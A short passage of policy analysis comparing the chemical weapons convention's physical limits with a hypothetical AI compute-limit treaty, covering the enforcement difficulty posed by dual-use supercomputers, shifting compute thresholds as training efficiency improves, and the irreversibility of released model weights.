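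The chemical convention's physical limits are much harder to copy. A chemist can study a nerve agent with a few grams, so being restricted to small equipment hardly hinders the research. Climate scientists need very large computers, which can also train large models. JUPITER could use up the hypothetical yearly limit in little more than a day. A country would therefore depend on records and inspectors to enforce the limit, whereas under the chemical convention the size of the vessels also restricts production.

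A gram of sarin will be as poisonous in ten years as it is today, but as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a stronger model each year. Treaty members would therefore have to revise the limits on computing regularly, perhaps while scientists were halfway through projects that the old limits allowed.

Inspectors can also weigh a chemical and have it destroyed, but they cannot recover a model that people have already downloaded. So for projects that publish their weights, approval has to cover the release as well as the training.
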